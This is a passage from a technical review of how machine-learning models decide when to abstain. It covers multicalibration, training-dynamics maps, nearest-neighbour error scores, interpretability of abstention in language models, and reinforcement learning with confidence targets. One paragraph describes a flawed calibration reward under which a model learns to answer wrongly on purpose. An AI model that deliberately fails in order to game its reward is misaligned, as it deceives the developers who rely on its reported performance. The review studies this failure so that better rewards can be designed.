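An engineer can use the groups to correct the score instead of setting a threshold for each group. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) describes multicalibration algorithms, which do this in a loop. An auditor searches for the subgroup where the predictions are furthest from the outcomes, and a learner adjusts the model to shrink that gap. The paper warns that estimates for small subgroups are noisy, so a correction based on a few cases can overfit.

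Casacuberta and Kanade, in *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention* (2025), prove that a single rule can then be nearly as good as a separate rule for each group. Their result is about yes-or-no questions, where the predictor h(x) estimates the probability of "yes". The rule answers "no" if h(x) is at most ε, answers "yes" if it is at least 1 − ε, and abstains in between. The predictor has to be calibrated overall and "multiaccurate", which means that its average error is close to zero within each group. (The groups here include finer ones, formed by intersecting the original groups with the classifiers in some reference class.)

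Under these conditions, the rule's overall error is small, and in each group it abstains at most slightly more often than the best error-free rule from the reference class. The best rule may differ for every group, and the groups may overlap, so one patient could be over 70, diabetic and scanned on the old machine. The limit on errors also applies to each group, but it is looser for smaller groups. In a group that makes up a tenth of the population, the permitted error rate is ten times the overall one.

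In one experiment on synthetic data, Casacuberta and Kanade calibrated a predictor within groups defined by small decision trees. With a penalty of 0.2 for abstaining, its average penalty per case was 0.139, compared with 0.194 for a small decision tree trained for that particular abstention penalty. The tree was barely better than abstaining on every case, which would have given an average of 0.2.

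### Drawing a map from the training process

All these methods start from regions that someone has chosen, such as scanners, classes or patient groups. If nobody knows in advance where a model will fail, the regions have to come from the model's own behaviour. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, draw such a map from the training process. A network passes over its training data several times, and each pass is called an epoch. After each of E epochs, they record the probability that the model gives to the true label y* of each training example x, and then calculate the mean and standard deviation:

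$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y^*\mid x), \qquad \hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\bigl(p_e(y^*\mid x)-\hat\mu\bigr)^2}.$$

On this map, "confidence" is the mean probability the model gives an example's true label across training epochs, and "variability" is the standard deviation of those probabilities. An ordinary confidence score uses the predicted label instead. An example whose true label gets probabilities of 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8 over five epochs has a confidence of 0.6 and a variability of 0.29. The map plots confidence on the vertical axis and variability on the horizontal axis.

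Swayamdipta and colleagues used the RoBERTa-large model to map four language datasets, and the same three regions appeared in each. Most examples were "easy to learn", with a high mean and low variability, so the model learned them early and kept getting them right. A smaller group was "hard to learn", with a low mean and low variability, because the model consistently gave the given label a low probability. The examples with high variability are called "ambiguous" because the probability the model gave the label kept changing during training, although some of them have only one plausible answer.

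The researchers wanted the maps for choosing and cleaning training data, not for deciding when a model should abstain. The maps are appealing for abstention because their regions come from recorded successes and failures, so no one has to guess that scanners or chest tubes might matter. Using them this way presents two difficulties.

#### Mislabelled examples

A model's prediction may differ from a label because the label is wrong. Swayamdipta and colleagues tested this on WinoGrande, a dataset of sentences with a blank to fill in. They first flipped the labels of 1% of the examples, choosing ones that had been easy to learn. After retraining, the flipped examples had moved towards the bottom of the map. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to recognise flipped examples from the mean alone and ran it on the original data. Two of them relabelled a sample of examples without seeing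 the original labels. On WinoGrande, 67% of the examples flagged by the classifier were mislabelled or unclear, compared with 13% of the others. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the figures were 76% and 4%.

Bishnu and Gondoputro (2022), in *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps*, found similar mistakes among the hard examples in SNLI. In one pair, the first sentence describes two dogs playing in the snow and the second describes two dogs outside, but the dataset labels the pair a contradiction.

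Wrong labels can make a system abstain where the model is reliable. For example, the model is right 85% of the time on X-rays from the new scanner with a score of 0.7. If the task has two classes and 10% of the labels for these X-rays are wrong, the measured accuracy is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1, or 78%. This is below the cut-off of 0.8, so the hospital would refuse all 200 X-rays. The total penalty would be 110 instead of 100, which is still better than the 130 from a single threshold, though worse label errors could reverse that. The map can partly fix this problem by showing which examples to relabel first. WinoGrande had only 31 flagged examples out of about 40,000, few enough for one person to check in an afternoon, while SNLI had about 15,000 out of 500,000.

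#### New inputs

The second, more basic difficulty is that both coordinates depend on the true label, which a new input doesn't have. Using the model's predicted label in its place can put some of the worst cases in the wrong region. Suppose that in a two-class task the true label of an example gets a probability of about 0.1 in every epoch. The example belongs in the hard region, but measured by the predicted label it has a mean of about 0.9 and low variability, just like an easy example.

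Changes in the predicted label during training can help identify doubtful inputs. Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, save copies of a network, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. They run each new input through every checkpoint and note which predictions differ from the final model's. Their simplest score depends only on when the last disagreement occurred. The system accepts the answer "dog" if the checkpoints switched between "cat" and "dog" only early on, but abstains if one of the last checkpoints still predicted "cat". A second score averages over the checkpoints, which makes it less sensitive to a single unusual one.

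The second score allowed higher coverage than softmax at low error rates. At an error rate of 0.5% on photographs of house numbers, the network could answer 88% of the time, compared with 70% using softmax. On photographs of cats and dogs, the figures were 86% and 68%. At an error rate of 2% on the house numbers, the advantage was less than one percentage point. The best rival method, which changes how the network is trained, achieved almost the same coverage as the checkpoint method in every test. The published version, *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics* (2025), extends the approach to regression and time series.

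The method needs no new labels or retraining, but it does need saved checkpoints, and each input must go through all of them. It also accepts any wrong answer on which the checkpoints always agreed. Rabanser and colleagues rely on the hypothesis that checkpoints usually still disagree late in training when the final answer is wrong, and their results suggest that this is often true for ordinary photographs. It is less likely to be true for the patients without chest tubes, because a model that has learned to look for the tube could give the same wrong answer from early in training.

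### Comparing an input with past successes and failures

A system can catch consistent errors by comparing a new input with similar labelled examples. If the model got most of those examples wrong, its answer to the new input is doubtful, however confident it is. The combined score that Heng and Soh tested on CLIP works this way. They derive it from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics.

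Let p_c(x) be the density at x of the inputs that the model gets right, and p_w(x) the density of those that it gets wrong. Consider all the rules that refuse some fixed share of the right answers. The lemma states that the rule letting through the fewest wrong answers is to accept x when the likelihood ratio

$$\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}$$

is above a cut-off. In the hospital example, the X-rays from the new scanner with a score of 0.9 include 570 of the 850 right answers and 30 of the 150 errors. Their ratio is therefore 0.67/0.20, or 3.35. The other three rows of the table have ratios of 1.00, 0.26 and 0.18. Any cut-off between 0.26 and 1.00 makes the model answer for the new scanner and abstain for the old one, as before.

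The ratio always ranks inputs in the same order as the probability of a right answer, because multiplying it by the overall odds of being right (850 to 150, or 5.67) gives the odds for that input. A ratio of 3.35, for example, gives odds of 3.35 × 5.67 = 19, or 95% to 5%. The ideal score is therefore the one Chow's rule requires. Heng and Soh's scores are meant to estimate the ratio without relying on the softmax probabilities.

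#### The two scores

Both scores use the network's internal representation of an input, a list of numbers φ(x) taken from one of its last layers. Heng and Soh run the model on labelled training data and separate the examples it classified correctly from those it got wrong.

The first score, Δ-MDS, summarises each set by its averages. For every class i, it stores the mean representation μᵢᶜ of the correctly classified examples of that class and the mean μᵢʷ of the misclassified ones. It also stores a covariance matrix for each set, Σᶜ and Σʷ, which describes how the representations spread around their means. Closeness to a set is

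$$D(x;\mu,\Sigma) = \max_i\, -(\phi(x)-\mu_i)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_i),$$

which is minus the squared distance to the nearest class mean, with distance measured relative to the spread (the Mahalanobis distance). The score is the difference

$$s_{\Delta\text{-MDS}}(x) = D(x;\mu^c,\Sigma^c) - D(x;\mu^w,\Sigma^w).$$

The score is high when x lies near past successes and far from past failures. If the representations in each set follow a normal distribution, it orders inputs exactly as the likelihood ratio does.

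The second score, Δ-KNN, keeps the individual examples. Let u_k be the distance from φ(x) to its k-th nearest neighbour among the correctly classified examples, and v_k the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the misclassified ones. Then

$$s_{\Delta\text{-KNN}}(x) = -\log u_k + \log v_k.$$

If the k-th success is at distance 0.5 and the k-th failure at distance 1, the score is log 2, or 0.69. Swapping the distances gives −0.69. In the experiments, Heng and Soh use k between 25 and 50 and replace each logarithm with the average over the k nearest neighbours, which worked slightly better. Δ-KNN doesn't assume normal distributions, but it is guaranteed to approach the ideal order only as the amount of data grows without limit.

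A multiple of the gap between the network's two largest raw outputs can be added to either score, with the multiplier chosen so that neither part dominates.

#### Results on changed inputs

Heng and Soh tested the scores mainly on images that had changed while the classes stayed the same. The table gives the AURC (lower is better) averaged over four tests. One test used only ordinary ImageNet photographs, and each of the other three added sketches, heavily corrupted images, or a newer collection of similar photographs. EVA is a large modern classifier, and ResNet-50 is a smaller, older one trained only on ImageNet.

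| Score | CLIP | EVA | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.115 | 0.054 | 0.165 |
| Gap between top two outputs | 0.074 | 0.041 | 0.162 |
| Mahalanobis distance, all training data | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.399 |
| Δ-MDS | 0.078 | 0.042 | 0.211 |
| Nearest neighbours, all training data | 0.131 | 0.056 | 0.364 |
| Δ-KNN | 0.073 | 0.043 | 0.253 |
| Δ-MDS with gap | 0.065 | 0.039 | 0.158 |
| Δ-KNN with gap | 0.064 | 0.040 | 0.160 |

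Separating successes from failures greatly improved the distance scores. On CLIP, it reduced the AURC of the nearest-neighbour score from 0.131 to 0.073. A score that measures only how familiar an input looks did worse than softmax on all three networks, so most of the distance scores' usefulness comes from the record of past errors.

The map compared much less favourably with the gap between the top two outputs, which needs no labelled examples. On EVA and ResNet-50, both Δ scores did worse than the gap, and on CLIP Δ-KNN was only marginally better. Combining a map with the gap gave the best average on every network, but the improvement over the gap alone was 0.010 on CLIP, 0.002 on EVA and 0.004 on ResNet-50. For ResNet-50 on the sketches, plain softmax did better than the best combination, with an AURC of 0.234 against 0.241.

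Heng and Soh may have got weak results on ResNet-50 because they drew its map from its training images. A network makes fewer mistakes on those than on new images, and the mistakes may differ in kind. CLIP was not trained specifically on the ImageNet classes, so its errors on the ImageNet training images should be more like its errors on new ones. Drawing the map from held-out images would avoid the problem, but would require setting aside more labelled data.

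On Amazon reviews that differed from the training data, the gain over softmax was as small as on familiar reviews, and the AURC fell from 0.139 to 0.136.

The maps did better when Heng and Soh mixed in images of new classes, on which every answer is wrong. Over four such tests, Δ-MDS alone had an average AURC of 0.057 on EVA, compared with 0.068 for the gap and 0.082 for softmax. On CLIP, Δ-KNN alone averaged 0.091, compared with 0.097 for the gap and 0.116 for softmax. Adding the gap lowered the CLIP figure to 0.083 but did not improve the EVA figure.

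## The case for training the model to judge itself

An engineer who uses a map has to build it from labelled cases, store it, and compare every new input with it. The third position is that the model should do this work itself. Its supporters mostly have language models in mind, because they can reply "I don't know" as easily as they can answer, and training can teach them when to.

The best argument for training a model to judge itself is that it computes much more while producing an answer than an outside score can use. A softmax score reduces the whole computation to a handful of probabilities. Alves and Vermeersch's linear classifier, which read a model's internal activations, identified right answers far better than the model's own scores did. The activations therefore seem to contain useful information that those scores lack, and a model that monitors itself could use all of it.

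A self-monitoring model also needs no outside system, so nobody has to maintain a second model or keep resetting a threshold. Users can say in the prompt how reliable they need the answer to be. A language model could also explain its doubt, for example by saying "I know the treaty, but not the year it took effect." The user would then know what to look up, which they couldn't learn from a score of 0.4.

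### How ordinary models decide when to abstain

A model might contain a good confidence signal and still not use it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary language models, without further training, rely on such a signal when they abstain. They took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a difficult set of factual questions, and had another model write three wrong options for each: one similar to the right answer, one dissimilar and one unrelated. For a question about who won an engineering award, the options were three people's names and "Golden Gate".

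In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. GPT-4o chose correctly 63.7% of the time. To get a confidence score, the researchers took the probability that the model gave to its chosen option and rescaled it on 1,000 separate questions to match the observed accuracy. The score ranked GPT-4o's answers well, with an AUROC of 0.90. The researchers also measured what they call verbal confidence by showing each model its own answer and asking how likely that answer was to be right, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

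The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt encouraged caution with the line "It's better to be safe than sorry" and a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one.

| Model | Right when it had to answer | Abstained when it could | Right among the answers it then gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% |
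| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% |

The last column divides the right answers by all answers given. (For Qwen and Gemma, the paper states slightly higher figures that don't fit its own counts.)

Kumaran and colleagues then fitted a curve that predicts abstention in the second phase from confidence in the first. In its simplest form, the curve is

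$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big((C-T)/\tau\big)},$$

where C is the model's confidence, T is the confidence at which it abstains half the time, and τ sets how gradual the change is around T. For GPT-4o, T was about 77% and τ about 20 percentage points. With confidence 20 points above T, the curve gives a 27% chance of abstaining, and with confidence 20 points below T, a 73% chance. A static threshold would give 0% and 100%. GPT-4o's built-in monitor therefore behaves like a soft threshold on a confidence score.

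The evidence that this threshold exists is stronger than the evidence for its value. The 77% comes from a fit that also accounts for question difficulty, while the paper's coefficients for confidence alone put T at 56%. A less cautious prompt might also have lowered T. With the same prompt, T was about 74% for DeepSeek and 38% for Gemma, so the threshold differs greatly between models.

The researchers also checked whether something other than confidence could explain the abstentions. They measured how often GPT-4o got each question right over 20 runs with the options shuffled, how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, and features of its wording and topic. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these, but it still left much of the behaviour unexplained. GPT-4o abstained on more than half the questions and gained only about five percentage points in accuracy, even though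 its confidence score ranked right answers above wrong ones 90% of the time.

### Raising and lowering confidence from inside

A correlation between confidence and abstention doesn't prove that one causes the other. In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues therefore changed the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B and observed the effect on its abstentions. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that each layer of the network reads and adds to.

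The researchers first found questions that Gemma had answered correctly and compared the probability of its best answer with the probability of abstaining. They took 25 questions where the gap was large and 25 where it was small, and averaged the residual stream over each set. Subtracting the small-gap average from the large-gap average gave them a direction in the network's internal space. Adding a small multiple of this direction as Gemma processes a new question should raise its confidence, and subtracting it should lower it.

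On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained about 28% of the time without any change, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the effect came from a shift in probability between abstaining and the real options, and about a quarter from a change in how Gemma turned a given level of confidence into a decision.

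That breakdown is less informative than it looks because Gemma abstains when the abstention option has the highest probability, so a measure that compares this probability with that of the best answer nearly restates the decision. The researchers also used this comparison to choose the questions that define the direction. The experiment shows that something inside Gemma controls abstention, but the direction may represent readiness to answer as well as confidence that the answer is right. The accuracy figures are consistent with this reading. Pushing Gemma to abstain rather than to answer cut the share of questions it answered from 93% to 33.5%, but raised its accuracy on those questions by only 5.5 percentage points, from 53.7% to 59.2%.

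### Following a threshold in the prompt

In the fourth phase, the prompt gave a confidence threshold from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten. It instructed the model to silently estimate the probability that its answer was right, answer if the estimate was above the threshold, and otherwise choose "5" to request help from a better-informed model.

All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, and both the threshold and the model's confidence in the first phase helped to predict when. But the models did not apply the threshold as written. For GPT-4o, the stated threshold at which it abstained half the time was roughly

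$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6,$$

with both quantities in percent. At a confidence of 80%, this gives 46%. GPT-4o would therefore abstain about half the time when told to answer if more than 46% sure, although its measured confidence was far above that. Even at a confidence of 100%, the formula gives only 82%, so with a threshold of 90% GPT-4o would abstain more often than not on its surest answers. DeepSeek came close to following the instruction, with a T₅₀ of about 76% at a confidence of 80%. For Gemma the figure was 54%.

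The wording of the prompt mattered too. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. An operator who sets a threshold in words would have to check how each model responds to that wording.

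### What the model's own rating adds

Verbal confidence was worse than the probability-based score at telling right answers from wrong ones. But it still helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for the probability-based score. The two measures were only weakly correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4. Whether the models abstain therefore depends on more than the probabilities of the answer options, which supports the idea that a built-in monitor has access to information beyond those probabilities.

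Kumaran and colleagues looked for that information by training linear models on Gemma's activations just before it answered. These models explained 58% of the variation in the probability-based score and 39% of the variation in verbal confidence. Once the activations were included, adding either measure did little to improve predictions of the other. Both measures seem to capture only part of the information in the model's internal state.

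But the activations were no better at identifying the right answers, with an AUROC of 0.59 for correctness compared with 0.62 for the probability-based score. (The paper gives 0.81 for the same score in its calibration test, so the size of these figures is uncertain.) This weakens the argument that a monitor inside the model can use everything the model computes, because the additional information helps only if it is about whether the answer is right. Alves and Vermeersch did find such information, but mostly in reading-comprehension answers, where the model was given the relevant passage, whereas Gemma had to recall isolated facts.

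The experiments also required each reply to be a single number, which left the models no room to reason. This made the decision easy to measure, but the experiments don't show whether the same mechanism operates when a model works through a problem, or whether a model can correctly explain its own doubt.

### Recognising a name

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), an earlier paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a more specific mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers broke the model's activity down into features, patterns that each correspond to a recognisable concept. One group of features, active by default when a user asks a question, leads the model to say that it cannot answer. Familiar names activate a second group, the "known entity" features, which suppress the first. The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but says it doesn't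 know when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name. When the researchers altered the activity of these features, the model invented a sport for Batkin.

This mechanism is a simple internal monitor. Its weakness is that the model can recognise a name without knowing the fact in question. The researchers think that some false answers arise when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model has little information about the person. For example, the model credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write.

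Kumaran and colleagues found almost no trace of either kind of confidence in Gemma's activations at the end of the question. The signal emerged only as Gemma processed the answer options that followed. A multiple-choice question may require a different kind of judgement from an open one, since the model can compare the options even if it would not have produced the right answer unaided. The two studies also used different models and methods, so they don't necessarily conflict.

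### The threshold hidden in abstention training

Since prompts give uneven control, researchers have turned to reinforcement learning. The model produces many responses, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. In the simplest form of abstention training, a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −L. If the model's answer has a chance q of being right, answering earns on average

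$$q - L(1-q) = (1+L)\,q - L.$$

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when

$$q > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

The penalty L therefore sets a confidence threshold. The model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 50% when L = 1, 75% when L = 3, and 90% when L = 9. If that chance is 60%, answering scores 0.2 on average when L = 1 and −0.6 when L = 3, so the model should answer in the first case and abstain in the second.

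This is equivalent to Chow's rule with the loss from abstaining set at d = 1/(1+L). A penalty of L = 4 gives a cut-off of 0.8, as d = 0.2 did in the earlier examples. Training builds the threshold into the model, but the developer still sets it by choosing L.

Much ordinary training sets L, the penalty for a wrong answer, to zero, so a wrong answer earns no less than an abstention. Guessing is then worthwhile whenever the model has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is one reason language models make up plausible answers. The TruthRL method uses L = 1, which suits users who would accept an answer with an even chance of being wrong. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, point out that any fixed penalty trains the model for only one level of risk tolerance.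 A developer who wants a stricter model generally has to train another one.

#### Rewards for reporting confidence

Training a model to state its confidence would avoid this, because each user could then apply their own cut-off. But the reward has to favour honest statements of confidence. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a right answer with stated confidence c earns 1 − k(1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −kc². The squared terms penalise the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, and k sets the size of the penalty.

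Suppose k = 2 and the model has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly. If it does its best and honestly states a confidence of 0.4, its average reward is −0.08. If it deliberately answers wrongly and states a confidence close to zero, its reward is almost 0. Training can therefore push the model to fail on purpose, because a deliberate failure is easy to predict. With k = 1, the average reward for an honest attempt rises to 0.16, so the model no longer gains by failing on purpose. Tan and colleagues found that models learn to exploit badly designed rewards of this general kind on some questions in practical datasets.

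The reward with k = 1 is also closely related to the threshold penalty. A model can be scored at every threshold p between 0 and 1, where it answers whenever its stated confidence is at least p and earns 1 − p for a right answer and −p for a wrong one. He and colleagues prove that twice the average of these scores equals the k = 1 reward, so rewarding honest confidence this way also rewards the right decision at every threshold. For example, a right answer with confidence 0.8 earns 0.96 under both the k = 1 reward and the doubled average.

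### Putting the target in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose another way to let users choose the threshold, which is to state it in the prompt. These explicit confidence targets tell the model to answer only if it is more than p confident, and the penalty for a wrong answer is

$$L = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Setting the penalty L to p/(1 − p) makes L/(1 + L) equal the target p. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 gives 9. The target varies from prompt to prompt during training, so a single model should learn to be bold or cautious on request.

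#### Why the first attempt failed

Wu and colleagues tried this in 2025 with a method called Explicit Risk Thresholding, but the model's rate of false answers hardly changed with the target. They blamed noise from training on many targets at once. Other researchers argued that one model may lack the capacity to serve every attitude to risk. According to He and colleagues, the training method instead has two problems: the algorithm discards most of the difference between targets, and the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the target approaches 1.

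The algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response. The table shows the advantages with and without the division for a group of eight responses, of which two are wrong and six abstain.

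| Target | Penalty | Divided: wrong | Divided: abstain | Not divided: wrong | Not divided: abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −1.73 | 0.58 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.73 | 0.58 | −6.75 | 2.25 |

With the division, a wrong answer gets the same advantage at both targets, although its penalty is nine times as large at 0.9. The same happens in any group with only two different rewards. If all eight responses have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve some of the difference between targets. These groups were rare and became rarer during training, so although the model saw different targets in the prompt, the size of the penalty almost never affected its training. Doubling the group size to 16 did not solve the problem.

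#### How RLEC restores the signal

He and colleagues call their own method RLEC. It leaves out the division, so the size of the penalty now affects training directly. At a target of 0.99 the penalty would be 99, and prompts with such high targets could dominate training and make it unstable. RLEC therefore multiplies all three rewards by (1 − p)ᵇ. The average reward for answering becomes

$$(1-p)^{\,b-1}\,(q-p),$$

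which is positive exactly when q is above p. The scaling changes how strongly each target affects training, but not which decision is best.

With b = 0, the penalties keep their full size. The model learned early to tell targets apart, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With b = 1, a right answer earns 1 − p and a wrong one −p, so every reward stays between −1 and 1, but the model barely learned to tell targets apart. RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, which gives a strong signal at first and more stability later. When the researchers put the division back, the difference between targets disappeared again, as their explanation predicts.

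Two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, were trained on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 questions about supplied passages. For some of the passage questions, the paragraphs containing the evidence had been removed. Each model was prompted to work through the problem, assess its confidence, and reply "I am not sure" if its confidence was below the target.

On average over eight benchmarks, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 made the smaller model abstain on about 49% of questions instead of 19%. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% target. Models trained with Explicit Risk Thresholding, TruthRL or a plain reward for correctness hardly changed their behavior when the target changed. RLEC also barely reduced the model's ability to answer, since accuracy with abstention switched off was within about half a percentage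 point of the accuracy from plain training.

#### Where the model still answers too often

The average combines benchmarks with very different results, as the next table shows for the larger model. The shortfall is how far accuracy fell below the target, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 0.9, with any target the model met counted as zero.

| Benchmark | Right when it had to answer | Shortfall, plain training | Shortfall, RLEC |
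|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.8% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 27.3% | 0.221 | 0.000 |
| HotpotQA (questions about passages) | 66.6% | 0.038 | 0.009 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.1% | 0.108 | 0.072 |
| AA-Omniscience (specialist facts) | 20.0% | 0.265 | 0.209 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (obscure facts) | 8.3% | 0.372 | 0.368 |

RLEC removed the shortfall on AIME, where the model fails on most problems. The researchers then varied the target in steps of 0.01 on the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Accuracy generally met or exceeded the target, even between 0.90 and 0.95, a range that training had not covered. As the target rose, the number of wrong answers fell much faster than the number of right ones.

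On SimpleQA-Verified, RLEC made almost no difference to the shortfall. He et al. suggest that errors there usually come from missing knowledge, which leaves less room to separate the questions the model can answer from those it can't. But a model that gets 8% of questions right could meet most users' needs by abstaining nearly every time. With right answers scored as 1 − p and wrong ones as −p, RLEC averaged −0.132 on this benchmark, while a model that always replied "I am not sure" would have scored 0. On AA-Omniscience, RLEC averaged −0.015, also slightly below 0.

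The training data may be part of the reason. A model can check a mathematical solution as it writes it, and can see whether a passage contains the evidence. Neither kind of question gives it much practice in noticing that it has forgotten, or never learned, an isolated fact. The experiments don't show whether adding questions about isolated facts would help. They also included only one training run per model in each setting, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

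One practical advantage of RLEC is that it needs no separate confidence report or outside cut-off. At equal coverage, its error rate was about the same as that of a system that uses both. RLEC still uses a threshold, but the user now writes it in the prompt.

### How current models score

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) also gives a rough idea of how well the latest commercial models decide when to abstain. It contains 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that always abstains scores 0. A wrong answer lowers the score as much as a right answer raises it, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%, the same threshold as in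 TruthRL.

When Artificial Analysis released the benchmark in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 40, seven points more than the previous leader (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, leaving 3,000. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the new version with a score of 67 and gets 79% of the questions right, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

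Much of this progress comes from greater knowledge. The company attributed Fable 5's lead mainly to higher accuracy, and a model that knows more answers can improve its score without getting better at recognising what it doesn't know. A second measure, the hallucination rate, is the share of the questions a model didn't get right that it answered wrongly, instead of abstaining or answering in part. Fable 5.2's figures imply that it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right.

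Newer models do not always abstain more. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain than its predecessor, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 points to 50%, although its overall score improved. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a similar pattern in Claude Fable 5.1, which attempted 93.4% of the questions. Compared with Fable 5, it got about 1.8 more questions in every hundred right and about 1.8 more wrong. Its score did not change, because a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer neither rewards nor discourages extra guesses that are right half the time.

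Some models are far more cautious. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have a hallucination rate of only 4%, so they almost always decline to answer when they would otherwise be wrong. This means they answer at most about 4% of all questions incorrectly. The three highest overall scores all come from settings of Fable 5.2, and the lowest of the three is 64, so the Gemini models must get at most about 68% of the questions right. The small model LFM3-1.7B has the next-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, which shows that a low rate doesn't require broad knowledge.

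The hallucination rate can also mislead when models differ in accuracy. A model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions has a rate of 57%. If it learned the answer to a question it had abstained on, the rate would rise to 60%, because the same 12 errors would be a larger share of the questions it doesn't get right. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in the company's overall index and gives accuracy twice the weight.

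The best model depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If each wrong answer loses 1 point, Fable 5.2 scores highest, with 79 right and 12 wrong answers per hundred questions. If each loses 9 points, which corresponds to a target of 90%, the same answers would score −29, worse than answering nothing. Fable 5.2 might abstain more if the prompt stated that penalty, but the benchmark's scores don't show how well it would adjust.

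## Does a map tell more than the confidence score?

At any given coverage, a system with a single threshold answers the inputs with the highest confidence scores. A map can lower the risk at that coverage only by changing the order of the inputs. In the hospital example, it did so by moving the new scanner's low-scoring X-rays ahead of the old scanner's high-scoring ones. How much a real map can lower the risk depends on how well the score already orders the inputs.

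### What separates a real system from a perfect one

Rabanser and Papernot compare a classifier with a hypothetical one that gives the same answers but ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If the classifier is right on a share a of all inputs, the best possible accuracy at coverage c is

$$\overline{\text{acc}}(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a,\\ a/c & \text{if } c > a.\end{cases}$$

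The gap is the difference between this and the accuracy the system actually reaches. Averaged over all levels of coverage, it equals the excess AURC. Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by the sum of five terms:

- label noise, because no model can always be right if the same input can have different labels
- limits of the model, which cost accuracy compared with the best possible classifier
- ranking error, the accuracy lost because the system accepts the wrong inputs
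- sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases
- a remainder for imperfect training and for changes in the data

In the hospital example, the model is right on 85% of X-rays, so a perfect ordering would make no errors at 80% coverage. The score alone fell 12.1 percentage points short of this and the map fell 7.5 points short, so the map removed 4.6 points of ranking error. The rest remained because the map could not separate right answers from wrong ones within a row of the table.

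The bound is more useful as a list of causes than as a measure of how much each contributes. The paper's formula for the model's limits can be zero even when the model always picks the less likely of two answers, and the bound then fails. Suppose every input has a 40% chance of being a "yes" and the model always answers "yes". At 40% coverage, a perfect ordering would be right every time and the real system 40% of the time. The gap is 60 points, but the bound's terms add up to only 40. Measuring the model's limits as the accuracy it loses relative to the best classifier fixes this. Label noise and model limits then add up to the whole risk of the accepted answers, which is always at least as large as the gap, so the bound holds even without the ranking term.

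The experiments show that the first two causes matter. On CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cars, larger networks came closer to a perfect ordering. The language model Gemma 3 4B had an excess AURC of 0.107 on all of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. Rabanser and Papernot sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed on them, so the noisiest quarter may include some that are merely hard. No map can predict a random label, but if the labels had no noise, every answer would be definitely right or wrong, and a good enough map could close the gap even for a weak model.

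### Why recalibration barely changes the order

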